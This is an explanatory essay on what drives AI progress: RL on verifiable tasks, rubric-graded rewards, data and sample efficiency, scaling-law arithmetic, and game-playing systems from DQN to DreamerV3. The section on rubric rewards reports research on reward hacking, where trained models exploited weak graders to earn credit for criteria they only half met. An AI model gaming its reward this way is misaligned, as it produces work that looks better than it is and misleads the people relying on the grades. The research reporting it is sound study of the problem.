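Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews the debate and notes that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally.

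Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found an exception. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions written in it, and chose a family of problems that their model never solved in 128 tries. Plain GRPO made no progress. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model could solve a few problems completely. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

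Partial credit and hints can both give a learner a start. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gave the model the beginning of a correct solution, adjusted the length of this hint to keep the success rate near 50%, and removed it before training ended. A small model trained this way solved 2.1 times as many new problems without hints as it did when trained with ordinary GRPO using the same amount of computation. Mixing in easier versions of a task can also work, according to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025).

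So the limit applies to the method on its own, and engineers can overcome it if they know enough about the task to guide the learner towards a solution. Programming and mathematics have plenty of test cases, worked solutions and easier versions of problems. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no solution to take a hint from and no obvious way to measure partial success.

### Prompts

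In the notation above, a prompt changes *x*, the text to continue, and keeps θ fixed, so the same network computes different probabilities. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. The model continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. The examples in the prompt worked like a very small training set.

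Prompts can also bring out skills that a model does not show by default. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a finding that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. If so, that training works partly by directing the model to use abilities it already had.

But a prompt cannot make up for a skill that training left weak, as the general models' poor results at Go showed. Its effect also ends with the conversation, so the user has to repeat the lesson next time. Amodei expects longer prompts to make up for much of this, since he thinks models already learn very well from material in a million-token context.

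### Why checkable tasks moved fastest

A verifiable task is one whose answers a computer can check automatically and with little computation. This matters for methods like GRPO, which score many attempts at every question. A program can compare final answers in mathematics or run tests on code millions of times without a person, and a model can seldom get the reward without doing the task. Guo and colleagues thought the main requirements were hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. Mathematics and code provide plenty of the first two.

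Verifiability does not fully explain which tasks AI learns quickly. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel pointed out that AI had been slow to learn to run errands on a computer, even though it is easy to check whether a parcel is on its way. Patel attributed this to such tasks not being "grindable". A developer can copy a software project into hundreds of identical containers and have a model attempt the same feature in each. But nobody can run a thousand purchases on Amazon in parallel, because the site blocks bots, and building copies of websites takes a lot of labour.

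Patel called this a naive theory from outside the laboratories, but it fits how GRPO works. The method compares attempts that start from the same point, so differences in reward come from what the model did. A day of trading in a real market is easy to score by the money made or lost, but nobody can replay it eight times to give GRPO a group of attempts to compare.

Some results also take too long to check. Patel and Sanderson discussed the French mathematician Évariste Galois, whose papers the academy of his day rejected. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of his ideas, which became group theory. So even in mathematics, it is much easier to reward a proof of a given statement than a fruitful new concept.

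Amodei's one remaining doubt about the long run is about tasks that are hard to verify. He told Patel that he was very confident about coding, but a little uncertain about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain of a reliable path to all of them, because he already saw skills spreading from verifiable tasks to others.

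### Rewards for tasks without an answer key

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real language model use involves open-ended writing, such as advice, explanations and fiction. To train models on such tasks, researchers increasingly have a second model grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted average:

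*r* = Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*c*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind: the response should recommend emergency care, list other warning signs and use plain language. A response that does the first and third but omits the warning signs earns 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. A mathematics problem is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is right.

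They trained one model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. The best rubric-trained models did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test than models whose grader gave only a mark from 1 to 10. The science result is smaller but more convincing, because HealthBench uses rubrics and the science test does not. In these runs, the grader did best when it read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, rather than adding up fixed weights.

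A rubric is still only a stand-in for quality, and models learn to exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models recheck the criteria that a grader newly marked as met during a model's training. With a weak grader on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% later. Often a criterion required two things and the grader had accepted an answer with only one. With a much better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

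Better grading did not entirely solve the problem. Judges preferred the model trained with the better grader when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they compared responses without it. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on medical, legal and financial questions. Models trained with one cheap grader came within about one percentage point, on average, of those trained with the best grader tested, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the top-end models used for the final evaluation. Very weak graders sometimes did harm. Plesner and colleagues also used rubrics to score the finished models, so their test could not detect faults that the rubrics left out, and their result conflicts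 less with that of Mahmoud and colleagues than it seems to.

Motwani and colleagues made rubrics harder to exploit and applied them to short stories. Their method relies on stories being easier to judge than to write. As evidence of this, when a model picked the best of several of its own stories, a stronger outside model usually also rated the pick above a typical one. They therefore had a frozen copy of the original model compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and rewarded each story by the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps they added a criterion and gave it half the total weight. Training against a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, but training with the growing rubric kept improving the model past 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

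That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve writing without an answer key, but much weaker evidence about novels, since the model was small, the stories were short and the comparison was with the model's own earlier work. Sanderson suspects that a model can tell a B essay from an A essay but not an A essay from something people would choose to read, and may even rate the duller piece higher. Training with such a grader would produce competent writing but not improve it beyond that.

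A mission to Mars is even harder to grade. A grader could check a plan against a list of requirements but, as with the medical rubrics, would miss any failure that nobody had thought to list. The mission itself would test the plan only once, after years of work.

### What it costs to formulate a task

The startup worker who answered Alexander in 2021 said data cleaning was more than 90% of the work. He or she also argued that most of the "understanding" came from assumptions people built in along the way. If that is right, much of the credit for a success belongs to the people who framed the problem, and progress on one problem is weak evidence about the next.

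General-purpose models are the best reply. In 2021 a company that wanted to sort customer complaints might have collected thousands of them, chosen categories, labelled each complaint and trained a classifier. Now it can describe the categories in a prompt, paste in the unedited complaints, and correct the instructions when the results look wrong. The reply largely holds in 2026 for tasks that people can describe in words and whose results they can easily judge, and for those tasks the 90% figure is out of date.

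It holds less well inside organisations, where a task depends on systems the prompt does not describe. Amodei gave the example of a company that has to change security permissions and rewrite an old program that checks its code before release. He said the model can rewrite the program, but somebody has to tell it to do so.

When prompting is not enough and a model needs more training, much of the work is now designing rewards and practice environments rather than cleaning data. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one generic checklist for all prompts. Expert knowledge also helped. On HealthBench, a model trained with rubrics that another model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without those answers. A model trained only to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%.

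The same experiment shows that AI can do part of this work. Rubrics written by human experts gave 34.8%, about the same as the machine-written ones. For the machine-written rubrics, people still supplied the knowledge but did not have to turn it into criteria by hand. Developers can also spread the cost of a good reward or environment over everyone who later uses the model, which a startup cleaning data for one classifier could not do. The saving is smallest for tasks like using websites, where developers may have to build a copy of each site before a model can practise on it.

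## Data: how much each new skill costs

Developers would spend less on rubrics and copied websites if models needed less practice. A learner is more sample-efficient when it needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill, and some people define intelligence as sample efficiency. If recent progress came from better sample efficiency, it should carry over to tasks that no developer has trained a model on. If it came instead from more and better data for each skill, success in one field is weaker evidence that models will succeed in the next.

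In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that data accounts for most of the recent progress in AI. He sees little sign that models learn from fewer examples than they did a few years ago. He thinks developers have broadened and improved the data, and used computation to make more of it. He counts reinforcement learning as a way to make data, since the model trains on its own successful attempts.

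### The comparison with people

Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

Patel finds similar gaps outside language. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience as training.

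### The expert-data industry

The market for expert data gives a better idea of what each new skill costs than these totals do. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit people to write training material, and Patel describes listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who draft realistic securities filings, and consultants who write market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The model then practises with GRPO, which can mean hundreds or thousands of attempts at a textbook problem that a student might do once or twice.

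Patel bases the estimate of "hundreds" of experts on job listings and the industry's revenue, not on any developer's records. Some of those experts may speed up the work or improve the result, so a model might have learned the skill tolerably well from fewer. But the spending is large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that Surge AI has revenue of over $1 billion and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments.

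Patel also argues that data must be the main driver of progress, because otherwise rivals would find it harder to catch up. He cites an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, a practice called distillation, but they cannot copy its architecture or settings that way.

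This is the weakest part of his case. Methods also spread, as when DeepSeek published how it had trained R1. Epoch AI offers another explanation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, a follower can match last year's leader with much less computation. Distillation would help, but fast catch-up does not show that it was the main cause.

### What an infinitely large model would save

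Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has far more connections than any language model has weights. Perhaps, then, models only need to grow. Patel answers this with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss at predicting text, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The *N* term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the *D* term is the extra loss from limited training data. The researchers fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

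The calculation then takes four steps.

1. **Find the best use of a fixed budget.** Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. The size term then falls by 0.34% and the data term rises by 0.28%. At the best split these changes cancel, so 0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term, and the size term is 0.82 of the data term.
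2. **Add the terms.** The loss above *E* is 1 + 0.82 = 1.82 times the data term.
3. **Make the model infinitely large.** The size term vanishes. To end up with the same loss as before, the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value.
4. **Convert this into data.** Using *f* times less data multiplies the data term by *f*<sup>0.28</sup>. Setting this equal to 1.82 gives *f* = 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5.

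An 8.5-fold saving in data, which Patel rounds to 10, would still leave a human advantage of about 6,000 to 120,000, compared with the original 50,000 to a million. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. By the same formula, enlarging the model 20 times to match the brain would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only 4.5, an even smaller saving.

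*A*, *B* and *E* drop out of the calculation, so only the exponents matter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents reduce the saving to a factor of 7.1. If the two exponents were equal, both would have to be about 0.1 for an infinitely large model to need a thousand times less training data.

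The bigger assumption is that the curve holds so far beyond the original runs, which used models of 70 million to 16 billion weights. The Chinchilla paper warns of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. Another reason for doubt is that the formula adds the effects of model size and data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that it errs systematically when one is very large relative to the other, and an enormous model with little data is an extreme case. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power gave more accurate predictions.

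Their correction does not rescue the idea that size is enough. Keeping the loss constant still means keeping the sum constant, so the same four steps apply with new exponents:

| Fit | α | β | Size term ÷ data term | Data saving from an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.05 | 7.1 times |
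| Videau and colleagues, existing set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 2.7 times |

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, came closer to testing the limit directly. They trained models of increasing size on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With the usual training method, the largest model did worse than a smaller one because it fitted the training text too closely. After they made the penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, toward a limit that the usual method would need 2.29 times as much data to reach. The 2.29 isn't directly comparable with the 8.5, because the usual method already went through the text several times with oversized models, but it doesn't suggest that data needs could fall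 by a factor of thousands.

A different training method could still put models on a different curve. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes training hugely oversized networks in very large steps on small, varied datasets. Gwern suspects that such networks would perform badly for most of their training and then arrive at solutions that generalise as people do. This hypothesis has not been demonstrated at scale, but a curve fitted to ordinary training runs cannot rule it out.

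The formula also measures loss at predicting text, which people do worse than language models. The calculation therefore supports only the conclusion that making present models larger will not close the gap, which is narrower than Patel's claim that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation cannot show how much of the gap comes from a better learning algorithm in the brain and how much comes from what people are born with.

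### Evolution and the senses

Amodei suggests that pre-training does some of what evolution did for people. If so, it is unfair to count only the words a person meets in one lifetime. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a leading model's weights. It is actually smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and loss functions, and that the brain still learns most of its connections within a lifetime.

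Even a small amount of inherited information could help a learner. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a detailed forum post that disputes Patel's kind of comparison, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on grid patterns generated by simple random rules before giving it any text. The model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns helped more than training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The rules would easily fit in a genome, but a gain of this size explains very little of the human advantage.

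Patel's better answer to the evolution argument is that even after pre-training, a model needs a great deal of data to learn each new skill. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Evolution cannot fully explain this difference, because by then the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens.

His 200 million words also leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel thinks including this sensory data would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it could match or exceed the data used for leading models. But the AI researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on the post that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, and people born blind are just as capable except at tasks that depend on sight. So most of this data cannot be essential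 to general intelligence.

### Fast learning in trained models

Trained models learn some things very quickly. The same post notes that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. The post argues that people, like these models, learn fast because they already know so much. In a 2018 experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when researchers made its objects unrecognisable.

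This is a good reply for tasks close to what a model has already learned. It is weaker for tasks further from that, such as Go, where Ma and colleagues used about ten million annotated positions to make a general model competent. A prompt's effect is also temporary, so developers still need training data for any skill they want a model to keep.

Byrnes proposed a fairer test for driving, in which a learning algorithm gets 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours at the wheel. He argued that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, since companies would otherwise have taken this much easier route. The post's author conceded that some ideas are missing, but gave about 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-learning system could match human drivers after roughly two years of varied driving. They disagree mainly about whether known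 algorithms would be enough if someone paid for a much larger model.

The huge amount of data Tesla needs is weaker evidence of a poor learning algorithm than the figures for language models are, because Tesla's cars can only run small models. Their computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. By the Chinchilla formula, enlarging a well-proportioned model reduces the data it needs by a limited amount, but shrinking it can increase the data needed without limit, and below a certain size no amount of data is enough to reach the same performance.

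### A cost that developers pay once

Patel himself argues that poor sample efficiency may matter little to a business. A person who had to read every public project on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never find work, but an AI developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $50 million and people used it a billion times, that would add five cents to the cost of each use.

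Paying to teach a model a skill looks much less worthwhile when only one company follows the procedure or the task changes every few months. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. By this argument, AI could take over much of common office work without any improvement in the learning algorithm, but remain weak at rare tasks that people would find no harder.

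### Algorithms, computation and data

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a developer needs to match an older model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months. The best-known study found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, while the computation used for training grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply together, the increase in computation accounts for slightly over 60% of the combined growth.

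That 22,000-fold gain includes both better algorithms and better data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find its sources by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the changes they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

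The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, however. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data, as in the Chinchilla paper | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

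The top two rows make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a series of inventions may therefore have been one architecture producing larger gains as computation grew. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had 29 million weights, and the experiments did not cover data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that gains have depended on scale but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that benefit from scale because they were scaling up. With less computation available, they might have looked for methods that work well in small models.

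Gains that depend on scale also make it hard to give a single rate of progress. Compared with an LSTM, a modern transformer design appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year, simply because compute budgets keep rising. The same design has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A forecast that extrapolates algorithmic progress therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer text with the gains from newer model designs. They trained small models on combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest design, GPT-2, to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives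 a factor of 44, but their yearly figure for changing both together implies only about 15 over the whole period, so the split between data and design is rougher than it looks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han started after the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Both teams found only modest savings from later design changes. Patel and Han add that many of those changes were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot show. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text, since they have less capacity for anything else.

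Data can also give better results because it is more similar to the test. One collection in the experiment, the Pile, includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, and it did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han attribute this to their questions being in everyday English prose. A programming test would probably have ranked the collections differently, so part of the 12-fold gain may be specific to the skills they tested.

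The evidence for more recent models is mostly judgement. Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data together now cut the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It suspects that data contribute most of this, partly because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training computation. The researcher Beren Millidge agrees in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge names only two algorithmic changes with a massive effect, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and an extra training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and both depend heavily on the data.

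### Whether sample efficiency has improved

A method that saves computation does not necessarily save data, so most of these studies do not settle whether models now learn from fewer examples. Epoch AI reports one attempt to separate the two kinds of savings statistically. That attempt attributed most past progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the analysis sometimes reversed the result.

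Experiments with a fixed amount of data are more informative. Kim and colleagues trained several large models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They estimate that this method, taken to its limit, would match the usual recipe with 5.17 times less data. In a second experiment, they took a pre-trained model and trained eight copies of it on repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The copies' averaged predictions beat those of a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

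Learners that practise inside their own model of a game can need even less data from the game itself. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that EfficientZero V2, one such system, beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play in each. But the system did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward.

Sample efficiency has therefore improved, but the gains in language are between about twofold and twentyfold, far too small to close a gap of thousands of times or more. Researchers achieved them mostly by using more computation, and in experiments, not in the training of leading models. Until recently developers had little reason to use extra computation to save data, because getting new text cost less than learning more from old text. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year while the computation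 used for pre-training grows fourfold, so saving data is becoming much more worthwhile.

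## Evidence from game-playing systems

Developers of game-playing systems have had little need to economize on data, because a program can generate more by playing against itself, which takes only computation. The score or final result supplies a clear reward, and in a board game a short piece of code can compute the exact position that follows any move. These advantages make it unusually easy to apply a learning algorithm to games. Games are a good way to test whether one learning procedure can master many tasks, but the results are a poor guide to how it would perform where these advantages are missing.

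### From Atari to Go

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. DQN's network takes in the last few screen images and gives back a number *Q* for each joystick action, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking it. After each action, the learner adjusts the weights to reduce

(*r* + γ max *Q*′ − *Q*)²

where *r* is the reward the action earned, max *Q*′ is the highest estimate for the next screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network had estimated 5, the action earned 1 point, and the best estimate for the next screen is 6. With γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94, so the learner raises the old estimate.

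DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but trained a new network from random weights for each. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders and dodge hazards for some time before earning any points. GRPO has the same difficulty with a question that a model never answers correctly.

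Programs like DQN choose actions without looking ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) notes that such methods were far behind the best programs at chess and Go, where precise lookahead matters most. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with search. According to *Learning to Play*, nobody had managed to write down good rules for judging a Go position, so AlphaGo had to learn to judge positions from databases of games.

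AlphaGo Zero replaced the human games with self-play in 2017, but parts of it still suited only Go. As Silver and colleagues explain, it turned every position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which works because the rules of Go are the same in every direction. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and its developers tuned the search for Go. AlphaZero dropped the rotations, allowed for draws and used the same search settings for every game.

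### AlphaZero's search and results

AlphaZero learns by imitating its own search, so the search has to choose better moves than the network does alone. During training it ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is now the average result the search has found after that move, on a scale from 0 to 1. *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves, and *c* is about 1.25. Schrittwieser and colleagues give this rule for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses the same constants in board games.

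Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average result of 0.55 and a network probability of 0.7, while B has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. A's total is 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.66, and B's is 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.68. The next simulation therefore tries B, which has a lower average but a higher total because the search has tried it less often.

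After the game, the learner computes AlphaZero's loss, (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖². (This *c* is a different constant.) Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predicted a result of *v* = 0.2. The search visited the moves in the proportions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the player won, so *z* = 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is −(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.18, which would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. The update makes the second move more probable and raises the predicted result. The next search then starts from better estimates, so it can give the network a better target.

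Silver and colleagues ran this loop separately for each game:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake a leading program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Opponent in the 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |
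| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games in parallel. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. During a match, however, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the promising moves.

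Chess programmers objected that the match conditions were unfair to Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed time of one minute per move. DeepMind answered in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

The chess and shogi results are better evidence of generality than the Go result. Silver and colleagues point out that Go suits a convolutional network, since its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. Chess suits one less well, because a pawn moves only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, but the same design still worked. Engineers did have to describe each game to it, using 17 grids of numbers for a Go position, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, and a different way of encoding the moves.

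### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator, which few tasks outside games have. MuZero learns a substitute, made of three functions that Schrittwieser and colleagues train together:

1. **Representation** turns what the player has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
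3. **Prediction** takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and an expected result, like AlphaZero's network.

MuZero plans by applying the representation function once and then the dynamics function for each imagined move. During training, the model predicts five steps ahead from a position in a real game, and the learner compares these predictions with the rewards, search probabilities and results that followed. The hidden state needs to contain only what helps to predict those three quantities, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

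AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to find the position after a move, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learned to search without them. It still needed the real game to supply the legal moves in the current position and the rewards. Engineers also still chose the input. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of AlphaZero's eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

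MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat R2D2, the best earlier program that learned without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. A version that reused old games more thoroughly needed only a hundredth as much play, about 39 days per game. Its median score was still seven times that of a human tester.

MuZero's settings were less uniform than AlphaZero's. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 50 simulations per move instead of 800, smaller batches, a different error formula for rewards and values, and a discount on later rewards. They also found that planning helped less in Atari than in Go. In Go, the learned model did as well as a perfect simulator even when MuZero searched for 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations, probably because the model's predictions were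 less accurate.

MuZero partly addresses Sutton's point that a system must learn how the world responds in order to plan outside games. It learned how its environment responded, but only in games it could practise at enormous length, and even among these, planning helped less in video games than in Go. Its dynamics function also predicted only one outcome for each action, and the method did not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

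### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the dispute over interfaces

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are much closer to everyday activity, because players act in real time and cannot see everything their opponents do. Building a system to play either one also took much more engineering specific to that game.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from records of StarCraft II games, then improved by playing many other versions of itself. In the final version, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of StarCraft's three races, which have different units. In matches DeepMind released in January 2019, AlphaStar won all ten games against two professional players.

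Critics said this was not a fair test of strategy. AlphaStar received information about every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around. It averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional, but in battle it could give bursts of commands faster and more precisely than any person can. One of the professionals then won a live game against a version that had to use the camera.

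DeepMind later limited the program's actions as well as its view and entered it anonymously in online games, where it finished above 99.8% of ranked players. This is better evidence of strategic skill than the ten wins, but it does not show superhuman play. The dispute matters beyond StarCraft because a program's score depends on both its decisions and how well its interface lets it see and act.

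In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champion team at Dota 2, a game for teams of five. Copies of one network controlled all five characters. The system played the equivalent of roughly 45,000 years of Dota 2 in training, and OpenAI restricted the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Engineers rewarded the system for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, as well as for winning, so it received useful feedback long before it could win.

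### DreamerV3 and what carried over between games

DreamerV3 is the strongest evidence for a single general learning algorithm. It learns a model of its surroundings, as MuZero does, and then trains on that model's predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in Nature in 2025) reports that the algorithm handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, and Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build with them.

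In Minecraft, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human demonstrations. The player has to gather wood, make tools and mine iron before reaching any diamonds, but the task rewarded each of these steps. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 finds diamonds only occasionally, and suggests that it may lack long-term memory.

| System | Games | Same for every game | Different or specially supplied | One set of weights for several games? |
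|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 Atari games | Network design, learning rule, settings | Game and score | No |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | – | Human games, features designed for Go | No |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | – | Rules, board symmetries, tuned search | No |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Self-play, search, loss, nearly all settings | Rules, coding of boards and moves | No |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | Three learned functions, search method | Inputs, amount of search, some loss terms | No |
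| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | – | Human games, league of opponents | No, and one network per race |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | – | Handmade rewards, limited characters | No, but one network for all five players |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Over 150 tasks, many of them games | Algorithm and all settings | Task and reward | No |

One training method can clearly produce strong players for many different games, but none of these systems was a single agent that could play many games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* leaves training one world model across several domains to future research.

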